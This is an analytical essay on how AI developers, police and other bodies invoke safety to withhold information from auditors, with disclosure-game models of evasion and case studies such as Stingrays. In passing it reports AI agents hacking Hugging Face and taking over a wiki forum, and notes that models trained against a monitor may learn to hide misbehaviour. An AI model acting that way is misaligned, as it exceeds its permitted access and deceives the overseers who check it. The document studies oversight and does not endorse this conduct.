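# When safety missions are invoked to deflect external oversight of AI

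## What it means to invoke safety against oversight

Organisations that exist to protect people sometimes argue that they can do so only if auditors, courts or the public stay out of part of their work. Police forces argue this about surveillance methods, intelligence agencies about sources, drug companies about trial data and, more recently, AI companies about their models. Some of these arguments are right. In other cases, organisations cite a real danger to withhold material that is merely awkward, or use the argument to hide failure.

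Suppose that before releasing an AI model, a company has its staff spend a month trying to make the model help them produce a toxin. They write a forty-page report on how well the safeguards held. The company has also hired an auditor to confirm its public statement that the safeguards work. When she asks for the report, the company refuses, saying that the report describes ways around the safeguards that any reader could use. It gives her only a one-page summary in which it calls the results satisfactory. She must decide whether to believe the company without reading the full report, which would settle the question.

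The company has made a *secrecy claim*, a statement that it must withhold information or access because disclosure would cause harm. The auditor is an *overseer*, meaning an outsider whose job is to check an organisation. Courts, regulators, inspectors general and legislatures are overseers too.

Police forces, intelligence agencies and drug companies were citing their public missions to resist oversight long before AI developers were. Police forces exist to catch offenders, know their own methods better than any judge does, and decide which methods would fail if suspects understood them. Intelligence agencies guard the state against threats that few outsiders can see in full, and estimate how much harm a disclosure would do. Drug companies make products meant to heal, hold the trial data, and are the first to judge whether the side effects are acceptable. AI developers say they are building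 a powerful technology safely. They have the fullest access to their own models and run many of the tests for danger themselves. In each field, the organisation asking for secrecy is also the one best placed to know whether it is needed. An overseer therefore cannot dismiss the request outright, but has good reason to examine it before granting it.

### Sound claims and bad ones

In *Law Enforcement Privilege*, Wexler (2025) examines a rule of US evidence law that lets police rely on the results of a secret method in court while withholding how the method works. When an officer testifies that secrecy is essential, she writes, the testimony may be accurate, or "mistaken, exaggerated, pretextual, or fraudulent". These four words describe different situations, as the invented report shows, though they are often used loosely.

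| Kind of claim | What defines it | What the auditor would find |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The harm is real, and the claim covers no more than the harm requires | Working methods for extracting toxin instructions on nearly every page |
| Mistaken | The organisation sincerely expects a harm that disclosure would not cause | Methods that other researchers published a year ago |
| Exaggerated | A real reason lies behind the claim, but the claim covers more material, or lasts longer, than the reason supports | Three pages of working methods and thirty-seven of failure rates |
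| Pretextual | The stated reason is not the real one | Some risky detail, and a failure rate that the company wants to keep quiet until after the launch |
| Fraudulent | The organisation knows that the facts it asserts are false | No methods at all, or no report, because nobody ran the tests |

The remedies also differ. A company that is mistaken about the danger may change its mind when someone shows it the published research. When a company exaggerates the danger, the usual remedy is *redaction*, which means removing passages from a document before others see it. For example, the company might cut three pages and hand over the rest. Neither remedy helps much when a company has made the danger up.

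According to Wexler, police may overclaim to conceal mistakes and negligence, to hide unlawful conduct, or simply to avoid the inconvenience of having their methods challenged. Even an organisation with a clean record may find auditors tiresome and cite danger to cut their questions short. Wexler still takes the case for secrecy seriously, because some lawful and reliable methods may stop working once would-be offenders know about them.

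To an auditor, all five rows of the table look the same because each is a refusal with a reason attached. In real cases, the auditor may not even get a reason. In August 2026 the White House declined to publish a framework for evaluating AI models that it had gone over with leading AI companies. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid input from outside experts or something else. Economists have a model in which staying silent reveals guilt, but it depends on conditions that this kind of secrecy tends to break.

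### Motive and merit

Suppose the auditor learns from a former employee that the safeguards failed in a third of the trials. The company has an obvious motive for hiding the report, but it may still be right that the report is dangerous, since a document that records many failures probably also records how to cause them. Its case against publication may therefore be stronger when the results are worse.

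An organisation's motive for secrecy is separate from whether disclosure would do harm, and US rules on classified information address both. *Limitations on classification*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids officials to classify information with the motive of concealing violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, preventing embarrassment, or restraining competition. It also forbids them to use classification to delay the release of information that does not require protection, and applying that clause requires someone to examine the information itself.

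In 2008, federal judge Royce Lamberth ruled that officials may properly classify information that would reveal a violation of the law, as long as they don't classify it in order to conceal the violation. The American Civil Liberties Union had sued for transcripts of detainee tribunals, citing the ban on such concealment in the presidential order on classification. The Federation of American Scientists' *Violations of Law May Be Classified, Court Rules* (2008) described the ruling as all but nullifying one of the main limits on national security secrecy.

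The logic of the ruling is hard to fault, because the same document can be both evidence of a crime and a real danger to security. The practical complaint is also fair, because a rule about purpose requires an outside challenger to prove an official's motive without seeing the document. An evaluator does better to start with whether the safety claim has merit, which can be checked against the document, and to treat a suspicious motive as a reason to look harder. Even proof that the claim was a pretext would not make the toxin report safe to publish, though it would make the company's other claims less credible. Sincerity is also weak evidence that a claim is correct, since sincere people often make mistaken claims.

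### Keeping the public out and keeping the overseer out

The company in the invented case argued that anyone who read the report could misuse it. That is an argument against publishing the report, which the auditor had not asked the company to do. She could sign a nondisclosure agreement, read the report in a locked room at the company's offices and leave without a copy.

*Public withholding* means keeping information from the public while at least one overseer can see it. *Withholding from the overseer* means keeping it from the body meant to check the organisation. If publishing the information would be dangerous, that is a reason to keep it from the public, but not by itself a reason to keep it from a reviewer who is bound to secrecy.

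Wexler makes the same point about courts. Judges can issue protective orders, which limit who sees a piece of evidence and what they may do with it. An order can restrict the material to lawyers or to experts whom both sides trust, require them to read it under supervision at a secure site, and make them return or destroy it afterwards or be held in contempt. Wexler writes that information police disclose on those terms "is still secret information". To withhold it from the defence as well, police must also argue that disclosure under such an order would create an untenable risk of a leak.

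If publishing a document would do harm *H*, and a reviewer bound to confidentiality would leak it with probability *p*, then showing it to her carries an expected harm of about *p* × *H*. A company that wants to exclude her therefore has to address *p* as well as the size of *H*. Wexler criticises the leading appeal rulings for inviting judges to presume a leak and weigh only the damage. When *H* is enormous, as it would be for instructions that could kill thousands, even a small *p* matters. But the company can usually reduce *p*, by allowing fewer readers or using a more secure room, before it considers excluding the reviewer. Excluding her also carries an expected harm, from faults that nobody outside the company finds.

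Not every court accepts that secrecy survives limited disclosure. In *In Re: City of New York* (2010), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the idea that New York could protect the secrecy of police field reports by showing them only to the opposing lawyers and filing them under seal. Reviewers also attract attackers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' risk reports, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. These objections concern *p*, which is the right subject for an organisation that wants to keep an overseer out.

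METR is a *third-party assessor*, an outside body that examines an AI developer's models or practices, either by agreement or under law. The developers it examines include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The two have been rivals since at least late 2022, when OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. Each therefore has commercial reasons for secrecy in addition to any safety reasons.

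METR's work for Anthropic includes a clear case of withholding information from the public. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that one of its models, Claude Opus 4.6, might act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. The public version had five redactions, four labelled "intellectual property protection" and one labelled "public safety reasons". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the full text, broadly accepted these labels. But METR said that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive though it contained no intellectual property, and that the safety label should have mentioned operational security too. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

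METR then considered *materiality*, which is whether the withheld information would change an overseer's conclusion, and reported that the redacted text had not influenced its own conclusions much. The public still cannot check that, but can rely on a reviewer who read the redacted text and did not make the redactions. This assurance is limited, because Anthropic also gave METR information in private correspondence, and METR did not review whether each item belonged in the public report.

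Seven months later, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), so in that case it withheld the system from the would-be tester itself. Because the same company can fall on either side of this distinction within a year, the distinction is more useful for classifying individual refusals than organisations.

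### What an organisation can withhold, and on what grounds

A report is only one of the things an overseer may need. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out what auditors of an AI developer should be able to get:

- documents, such as incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs;
- access to the system, which runs from putting questions to the model up to inspecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and testing versions without safety guardrails;
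- interviews with staff, to check the documents and fill the gaps in them.

A developer can also withhold time from evaluators, for example by giving them full access on Friday and wanting the findings on Monday. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and Casper, 2026) treats the evaluation timeframe as a separate aspect of access, alongside access to the model and information about it.

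How much a refusal of access hinders an audit depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits by training small neural networks to act as auditors with varying resources. Extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access to the model when the task was to estimate how differently it treats two groups. But access to the model's internals was decisive when the task was to catch a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. These two experiments used small purpose-built classifiers, so the results may not carry over to large commercial models. If they do, refusing deep access hinders the auditor most when she has reason to distrust the developer.

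An organisation can also show an overseer everything but still control what she publishes. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Both companies had recently endorsed editorial independence for evaluators. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to sign off on reports by new firms. OpenAI said it removes secret details and lets reviewers disclose when the cuts were large.

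Reviewers can reduce the effect of that control by describing it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They stated that, apart from cuts they flagged, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Limits on publication matter less when the overseer has powers of its own. A regulator can act on a finding it isn't allowed to publish, while a hired evaluator has little influence except through its report. Brundage and colleagues accordingly propose giving the full audit report to the board, the executives and in some cases regulators, and a summarised or redacted version to everybody else.

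The reasons for a refusal also need to be distinguished. In the dispute over publication rights, the companies said they were worried about trade secrets, and nobody would be physically harmed if a rival learned one. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law limits access to some datasets and that export controls may restrict whether foreign nationals can see certain information. Each reason calls for a different remedy. Removing names may answer a privacy objection, and choosing eligible staff may answer an export rule. To protect trade secrets, the negotiators have discussed barring evaluators from working inside two rival companies at once, Reuters found. A company that calls all of these reasons "safety" makes the remedies harder to see, and makes what may be an ordinary business interest seem as serious as a possible catastrophe.

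The grounds are not always easy to separate. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. METR encountered such an overlap in its review. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 resembled its predecessor closely enough in training and capabilities that dangerous hidden goals were very unlikely. It told METR privately how the scale and training had changed between the two models. Partly because of those details, METR concluded that the older model's behaviour could not give strong assurance about the newer one.

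## Why silence alone does not reveal who is hiding something

The auditor in the invented case can't simply assume that the company would have handed over its forty-page report if the results were good. In 1981 two economists worked out that this inference depends on outsiders being able to tell whether a silent party was free to speak. When an organisation cites safety, that freedom is usually in dispute.

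### How silence can give away a bad result

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) studies a seller who knows how good his product is and faces buyers who don't. Suppose he sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box can hold anywhere from zero to 100 apples and that he has counted them. He can withhold information, but he can't lie, because anyone can open the box afterwards and count. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have gained by promising at least three. By the same reasoning, if he promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six.

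Economists call this process *unravelling*, and it starts with the safest developers. Suppose that each AI developer has measured its model's safety as a number between 0 and 1, that all values are equally common, and that any developer can publish proof of its number for free. Each wants outsiders to rate it as highly as possible. If outsiders assumed that silent developers were average, they would rate them 0.5, and every developer above 0.5 would publish to get a better rating. Those still silent would then average 0.25, so outsiders would rate them 0.25, and the developers between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish too. The rating for silent developers keeps halving until only the least safe developer has nothing to gain by publishing.

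Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with what he called a persuasion game, in which an interested party chooses what to show a decision-maker. His examples include a salesman facing a consumer and a regulated firm facing a regulator. The decision-maker responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the interested party does best by disclosing everything.

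If this held for AI developers, oversight would be easy. A law against lying would be enough, which would answer Grossman's policy question of whether the law must also require disclosure. The auditor could assume that the report the company refused to share was bad, and that "satisfactory" in the company's summary meant only just satisfactory.

Milgrom stated that the result requires the buyer to be able to verify both the facts the seller reports and the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested relaxing this requirement by making the amount of information the seller holds random and impossible to check, but did not pursue the idea.

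### An innocent reason that outsiders cannot check

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not affect their firm's future earnings. One explanation, which became a standard model in this field, is that a manager sometimes has no information and cannot prove that. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no news.

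Two incidents at OpenAI illustrate the problem. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) recounts that OpenAI recognised the agents that broke into Hugging Face as its own only after Hugging Face had announced the attack, so it could not have admitted responsibility earlier. But when the press revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over an obscure German wiki forum, the company's leadership had reportedly known for weeks. Before the news broke, outsiders could not have told whether OpenAI was silent because it didn't know or because it was withholding what it knew.

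With a secrecy claim, the innocent reason is instead that the developer has the results but publishing them would do real harm. Dye's logic still applies as long as outsiders can't tell a genuine reason from an invented one. Let *p* now be the share of developers with a genuine reason to withhold. These honest withholders stay silent however good or bad their results are. The other developers could safely publish, and do so whenever it would improve their rating. An *evader* is a developer that could safely publish but stays silent and cites a danger.

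Let *t* be the quality that outsiders infer from silence. A developer that is free to publish will do so if its *x* is above *t* and evade if its *x* is below *t*. The silent group therefore contains:

- honest withholders, who are a share *p* of all developers and have an average quality of 1/2;
- evaders, who are a share (1 − *p*)*t* of all developers and have an average quality of *t*/2.

For outsiders to be right on average, *t* must equal the average quality of the whole silent group:

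*t* = [*p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*t*²/2] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*t*]

Multiplying out gives (1 − *p*)*t*² + 2*pt* − *p* = 0, and the positive solution is

*t* = (√*p* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) = √*p*/(1 + √*p*).

Substituting this into *p* + (1 − *p*)*t* gives √*p* as the silent share of all developers. Evaders therefore make up √*p* − *p* of all developers and 1 − √*p* of the silent ones.

Suppose a quarter of developers have a genuine reason to withhold, so *p* = 0.25. Unravelling begins as before, with outsiders rating silence at 0.5 and the better developers publishing. But the honest withholders stay in the silent group and keep its average up, so the rating falls to 0.35, then to 0.334, and settles at 1/3. Half of all developers are then silent, and half of those are evading, so an auditor who knows only that a company refused can do no better than chance at judging whether it is evading.

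| Developers with a genuine reason (*p*) | Quality inferred from silence (*t*) | Silent developers | Evaders, as a share of all developers | Evaders, as a share of the silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 9% | 90% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 20% | 16% | 80% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 64% | 0.44 | 80% | 16% | 20% |
| 81% | 0.47 | 90% | 9% | 10% |

When genuine reasons for withholding are rare, few developers refuse to publish, but most who refuse are evading. At *p* = 0.04, four fifths of the silent developers are evaders. When genuine reasons are common, most refusals are honest. The share of all developers who evade, √*p* − *p*, peaks between these extremes. Its slope, 1/(2√*p*) − 1, is zero at *p* = 0.25, where a quarter of developers evade. Reducing the number of genuine reasons, for instance by finding safe ways to release more material, therefore does not always reduce evasion.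 If *p* fell from 64% to 25%, the share of developers evading would rise from 16% to 25%, because more developers would have no genuine reason to withhold and silence would still be fairly respectable.

Outsiders underrate honest withholders because they cannot tell them apart from evaders. At *p* = 0.25, the honest withholders' average quality is 1/2 and the evaders' is 1/6, but outsiders rate both groups at 1/3. A developer with excellent results and a real reason for secrecy therefore has an incentive to let someone check that reason.

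Developers would not necessarily withhold less if their products were better. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye 2015) models a seller who may hold an estimate of his asset's value. The chance that he withholds it does not depend on the average value of such assets. If every developer became safer by the same amount, buyers would also expect silent developers to be safer. The cutoff below which developers withhold would then rise, and just as many would fall below it.

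### Whether people distrust silence enough

The argument so far assumes that outsiders draw exactly the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people do this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a simple laboratory game in which senders held private information and receivers had to act on whatever the senders chose to reveal. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed.

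Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much a sender withheld depended strongly on how she expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. The receivers' actions and stated beliefs suggested that many were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

In the worked example, trusting silent developers too much leads many more developers to evade. If outsiders give a silent developer the average rating of 0.5, every developer below 0.5 that is free to publish will evade. At *p* = 0.25, evaders then make up 37.5% of all developers instead of 25%, and 60% of the silent ones.

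Professional auditors are probably more suspicious than the average experimental participant. But they seldom get the feedback that helped the receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment, because an auditor who accepts a refusal rarely finds out what was in the report. Sometimes later events reveal what was withheld. Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, notes that if investors learn bad news from elsewhere, and managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared, the managers must have been withholding it. Similarly, an AI developer that calls its test results too dangerous to publish, then publishes them to calm people after an incident, reveals that danger was not its real reason for withholding them.

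### What a checker changes

Suppose a reviewer checks developers' reasons for withholding information, exposes half of the false ones, and publishes the true quality of each developer it catches. The reviewer never accuses a developer whose reason is true, and getting caught carries no further penalty. Some review bodies have the necessary access, but few are this reliable.

An evader now has an even chance of keeping the rating *t* and an even chance of having outsiders learn *x*, which is the rating it would have received by publishing. Evasion is therefore still worth trying for any developer whose *x* is below *t*, because at worst it receives *x* anyway.

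The checker also changes what silence means. Only half of the evaders remain in the silent group, so the equation for *t* becomes

*t* = [*p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*t*²/4] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*t*/2].

At *p* = 0.25 this gives a *t* of about 0.387, up from 0.333. Silence is more credible after a check, so developers with an *x* between 0.333 and 0.387, who would previously have published, now stay silent. Attempts to evade rise from 25% to about 29% of all developers. The checker catches half of them, which leaves about 14.5% undetected alongside the 25% with genuine reasons, so evaders fall from 50% to about 37% of those still silent. The check is clearly worth having, but if developers did not react to it, only 12.5% would escape.

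*The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2020) found the same reaction in a more general model of companies and financial analysts. Firms disclose less when extra analysts mostly uncover what the firm already knows, and more when the analysts mostly uncover what it does not. In both cases the public ends up better informed overall. The paper cites research on firms that unexpectedly lost analysts when brokerages merged or closed. One quarter later these firms were publishing more earnings guidance, which only partly offset the damage to trading in their shares.

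The effect of checking also depends on what the checker examines. Suppose it tests the models instead of investigating reasons, and publishes a safety score for half of all silent developers. Honest withholders and evaders then leave the silent group in equal proportion, so *t* stays at 1/3 and attempts stay at 25%. This kind of check would suit cases where the details of a report are dangerous but the score is not.

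A checker may also deter more evasion if it reveals only that a developer's reason was false, and not what the developer's results were. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, firms withhold less when investors are more likely to find out whether a firm has information. The worked example can produce a similar effect if a developer that has been caught can't then improve its rating by publishing. Outsiders will assume that its results are typical of evaders, which is a worse rating than the best evaders deserve. Those developers therefore publish instead, and attempts at evasion fall to about 20%.

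### Why penalties matter as well as detection

If getting caught carries no penalty, a developer loses nothing by trying to evade. Suppose instead that an evader who is caught also loses a fixed amount *k*, measured on the same scale as the rating. If the checker catches half of all false claims, evasion then benefits only developers whose *x* is below *t* − *k*.

| Arrangement, at *p* = 0.25 | Quality inferred from silence | Developers who try to evade | Evaders, as a share of those still silent |
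|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| Checker exposes half, no penalty | 0.39 | 29% | 37% |
| Same checker, penalty of 0.1 | 0.39 | 22% | 30% |
| Same checker, penalty of 0.5 | 0.50 | None | None |

A penalty of a tenth of the scale is enough to bring attempts to evade below their level before anyone checked. At 0.5, even the worst developer gains nothing by evading, and honest withholders get the rating they deserve. In general, if the checker catches a share *q* of false claims, the penalty needed to deter everyone is (1 − *q*)/(2*q*). This is about 0.06 if the checker catches nine in ten false claims, but 4.5 if it catches one in ten, which is several times the most a developer could gain from a good rating.

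The form of the penalty matters too, as Dye's 2015 paper shows. In his model, a seller who has withheld bad news pays damages if a fact finder discovers it, and the damages are a multiple *β* of the amount by which the buyer overpaid. If the fact finder succeeds with probability *q*, and the seller keeps the original payment, then withholding pays whenever

(price if silent − price if disclosed) × (1 − *qβ*) > 0.

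As long as *qβ* is below 1, the second factor is positive and the seller decides just as he would if there were no damages. Bigger secrets bring bigger damages, but they also bring bigger gains, and the gains still outweigh the damages. Dye found that damages can even increase withholding. Because the buyer receives them, he will pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing. Better detection can also increase withholding, since it makes the compensation more likely. But Dye also found that sellers facing higher damages put more effort into the asset beforehand, so they are less likely to have bad news to hide.

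This suggests that fining an AI developer a modest amount in proportion to what it gained by evading may deter nobody. In the worked example, where half of all evaders are caught, such a fine has no effect until it exceeds the undeserved part of the rating. A fixed fine paid to the state works better, because it affects even small evasions and does not make silence more valuable to customers.

Loss of reputation is a weaker substitute. Frenkel and colleagues considered a penalty that grows with investors' suspicion that a manager is withholding information, and found that it leads to more disclosure but never to full disclosure. This is probably because suspicion fades as evasion becomes rare, and the penalty shrinks with it. Penalties for concealment may also affect other parties. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) found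 that, under some conditions, disclosure by one informed party encourages disclosure by others when concealing is costly. When disclosing is costly instead, one party's disclosure discourages the others from disclosing, and additional sources can leave the audience worse off.

This assumes that the checker never mistakes an honest claim for a false one. If it did, a heavy fine would push some developers to publish dangerous material. An overseer can therefore threaten large penalties only to the extent that it can recognise genuine reasons for withholding.

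### Where the assumptions fail for AI

The numbers above illustrate how the incentives work and are not an estimate of how many AI developers are evading oversight. Several of the assumptions behind them are doubtful in practice.

The developer is assumed to know its own *x*. Hochberg argues that a developer that trains a model to stop misbehaving can't tell, from the monitor it used in training, whether a fall in detected misbehaviour means the model has stopped or has learned to hide it. Such a developer may publish a good score that it believes is accurate but isn't.

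The argument also assumes that proof is free and conclusive. Anyone can count apples, but Grossman noted that a third party could not easily check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Many claims about AI safety are similarly hard to check. Hochberg notes that developers have no agreed standard for reporting misalignment, so even a willing developer may struggle to prove that its results are good. Its silence is therefore weaker evidence that they are bad.

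Overseers also have limited time. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only *k* of the seller's *N* pieces of data. The seller then reports the *k* most favourable, and a sensible buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. An auditor who receives ten impressive test results out of a possible hundred should likewise assume the other ninety are no better than the worst of the ten, provided she knows they exist.

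In the worked example, having a genuine reason to withhold results is unrelated to quality. This is probably wrong for AI, because worse results tend to be more dangerous to publish. If honest withholders had an average quality of 1/3 instead of 1/2, outsiders would rate a silent developer's model at about 0.24, and evaders would fall from 25% to about 18% of developers. Outsiders would then have reason to think less of the model, but less reason to suspect bad faith.

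The example also assumes that withholding is either entirely honest or entirely evasive. Real claims are often exaggerated. A developer might cite the danger of three pages to withhold thirty-seven others that are only awkward, and such a developer is both withholding honestly and evading oversight. A checker who asks only whether the danger is real will approve withholding all forty pages.

The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows *p*, the share of developers with a genuine reason for silence. Outsiders need it to interpret silence, and the developers who could tell them benefit from making it sound high. Suppose outsiders believe *p* is 25%, and therefore rate silence at 1/3, when *p* is actually 4%. Every developer below 1/3 that is free to publish will then evade. These evaders make up 32% of all developers, twice as many as if outsiders had known the truth, and almost nine in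 ten of the silent ones.

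## Policing: keeping methods secret so that suspects cannot evade them

Outsiders rarely know how many secrecy claims are genuine, but they can examine the reason given for a particular claim. US police justify hiding surveillance technology mainly by saying that criminals who knew about it could evade it. In *Secrecy & Evasion in Police Surveillance Technology*, Manes (2020) calls this the *anti-circumvention argument* and concludes that the way US law now applies it produces far more secrecy than it can justify.

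### When secrecy prevents evasion

Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A police method works partly because the people it targets don't know about it, or don't know how it works.
2. If the police disclosed it, some of those people would find out.
3. They would then change their behaviour and escape detection.
4. The undetected crimes would do more harm than the disclosure did good.

Sometimes every step of the argument for secrecy holds. Wexler describes an FBI hacking tool that identified computers visiting websites devoted to child sexual abuse material. Someone leaked it to Reddit, and within twelve hours developers had patched the software flaw it exploited, which made the tool useless. Hardly anyone outside the FBI had known about the flaw, it was easy to fix, and the leak contained the detail needed to fix it.

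The argument is much weaker when any of those conditions is missing. Criminals already know that police take fingerprints, but police still solve crimes with them because it is hard to avoid leaving any. Knowing how often officers search a database of car journeys would not help a smuggler choose which road to take.

Koningisor (2023), in *Police Secrecy Exceptionalism*, gives an example from Maine, where the state police could refuse to confirm or deny that records exist (a *Glomar response*). In 2020 an officer defended this power at a legislative hearing. He said police had disrupted a network of pharmacy robbers by putting GPS trackers in opioid bottles, and could not have done so if forced to reveal the technique. Koningisor replies that the public knows police use GPS trackers, and that anyone who asks about trackers in opioid bottles has presumably already thought of the idea. Official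 confirmation might still have helped robbers, but the officer himself confirmed the technique by describing it at the hearing.

Computer security specialists hold that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Moshirnia, in *No Security Through Obscurity*, traces criticism of such secrecy to 1853, when people feared that publications about locks would inspire a wave of lock-picking. The reply was that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". A good lock stays secure even if a burglar has the drawings, because he still lacks the key.

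Police methods often have something like a key as well. A force can explain how it supervises undercover officers without naming any of them. But the FBI's hacking tool had no separate key, because its design consisted largely of the flaw it exploited. According to Freedom to Tinker's *Security by Obscurity*, the legal scholar Peter Swire argues that secrecy helps little when an attacker can easily and safely probe a system to learn how it works, and makes more sense when probing is impossible, difficult, risky or pointless. Anyone can look for a roadside camera at no risk, but a drug dealer who tests whether his new partner is a police officer may get only one attempt.

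### Stingrays

A Stingray, or cell-site simulator, imitates a mobile phone tower to collect information from nearby phones. Wexler writes that for over a decade, police across the United States kept these devices secret while using evidence from them in court. The sale contracts required police to withhold information about how the technology worked, even "in response to court ordered disclosure".

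Officers routinely used Stingrays without a warrant. When they did apply for one, some left out facts, making their applications misleading. Some lied about the technology in hearings, and others refused to answer questions about it on the witness stand. When judges rejected the claim to secrecy, prosecutors in some cases dropped the charges instead of disclosing the information. In Tallahassee, Florida, they made a plea deal with defendants who had robbed someone with BB guns.

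Police also withheld records requested under public records laws. The Nation's *American Military Technology Has Come Home—to Your Local Police Force* reports that the US Marshals Service seized Stingray records that police in Sarasota, Florida, were about to give to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The Marshals claimed to own the records because they had deputised one local officer. Police in Sunrise, Florida, would neither confirm nor deny having Stingray records, although they had posted purchase records for the devices on their website.

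A defendant representing himself exposed the secret after spending years in prison researching the police department that had arrested him. In 2015 the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security adopted policies requiring warrants, and over the next two years several courts ruled that the Constitution required them too.

The fear of evasion had some basis, since by 2016 an Android app could defeat the device. But the police were also hiding their lack of warrants, and knowing about that would not have helped a suspect hide his phone. Stingrays also remained useful after they were exposed. Wexler cites a 2023 inspector general's report which found that the Secret Service and the immigration enforcement agency were still using them, and still not always following the rules. The claim that Stingrays had to be kept secret to prevent evasion was therefore at best exaggerated, and the excess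 secrecy delayed for years the court rulings that restricted the searches.

### Secret methods in criminal trials

A contract does not entitle the police to disobey a judge, but they can resist disclosure under the *law enforcement privilege*, the evidence rule that Wexler examines. Judges developed the privilege case by case to protect methods that would stop working if they became widely known. A judge first decides whether the privilege applies, then weighs the interest in secrecy against the defendant's interest in disclosure.

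To decide, the judge may inspect the disputed material in private, which is called an *in camera review*. The police can explain their position during the review, but the defence lawyers are not present to challenge it. Some judges take an officer's word without looking at the material.

Wexler found that more than 1,100 federal court opinions mentioned the privilege by name over roughly forty years. The count includes cases the police lost and leaves out disputes that never led to a written opinion, so it shows that the privilege is common but not how often it succeeds.

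Many of the disputes are about software. In *United States v. Pirosko* (2015), the defence wanted to test an internet monitoring program that had produced evidence against the defendant, hoping to have the evidence excluded and to challenge its accuracy. The trial court and the federal appeals court both refused, relying on the privilege. Later documents and rulings have cited the appeal decision over 400 times. In *United States v. Clements*, a judge refused to let the defence test a program whose output was the only evidence of guilt on several charges.

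The anti-circumvention argument is harder to apply to these requests than to a request for publication. Knowing a program's error rate would not help anyone evade it. But an expert needs a working copy to measure that rate, and a leaked copy might help people evade the program, so the central question is how likely a court-supervised expert is to leak it.

Refusing such tests can also be dangerous, because accepted forensic methods have turned out to be wrong. FBI analysts gave flawed testimony about hair comparisons for twenty years, which contributed to at least 32 death sentences. Fourteen of the people sentenced were executed or died in prison. Wexler argues that such errors might never have been discovered if the methods had been secret.

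Police lose very little by using the privilege. Without it, a force protecting a method would have to give up the evidence or run a second, open investigation to find it again. Wexler would limit the privilege by asking how carefully police had guarded the information before the dispute began.

### Why police get more secrecy than other agencies

Public records laws give access to people who are not on trial, and in theory they bind the police like any other agency. In 2019 the transparency activist Emma Best sent nearly identical requests for records on the hacker group Anonymous to 68 state and local police departments. One department asked for a fee of $1.25 and another for more than $130,000. About a third never answered or never followed up, and 15 said the law exempted the records from disclosure. Only eight released anything, mostly copies of the same six-page federal memo.

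Koningisor uses this example to introduce what she calls police secrecy exceptionalism. She argues that it has three sources: legislators write exemptions for the police into public records laws, judges interpret these exemptions generously, and police departments add obstacles, such as not replying or not creating records. Best's requests cannot show that police are worse than other agencies, because she sent them only to police. Koningisor acknowledges that this is hard to prove with existing data, though journalists and activists who often request records say that police are especially difficult.

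She says judges and legislators are this generous because they tend to give way once an agency mentions public safety. Maine's legislature allowed Glomar responses after the attacks of September 11, 2001. When it considered repealing the provision in 2020, nobody at the hearing could say why it had been adopted. Federal law exempts police guidelines from disclosure if releasing them could "risk circumvention of the law". But according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 7(E)*, courts disagree about whether an agency must show any such risk to withhold investigative techniques, so in some courts it can keep them secret without arguing that disclosure would help anyone evade the law.

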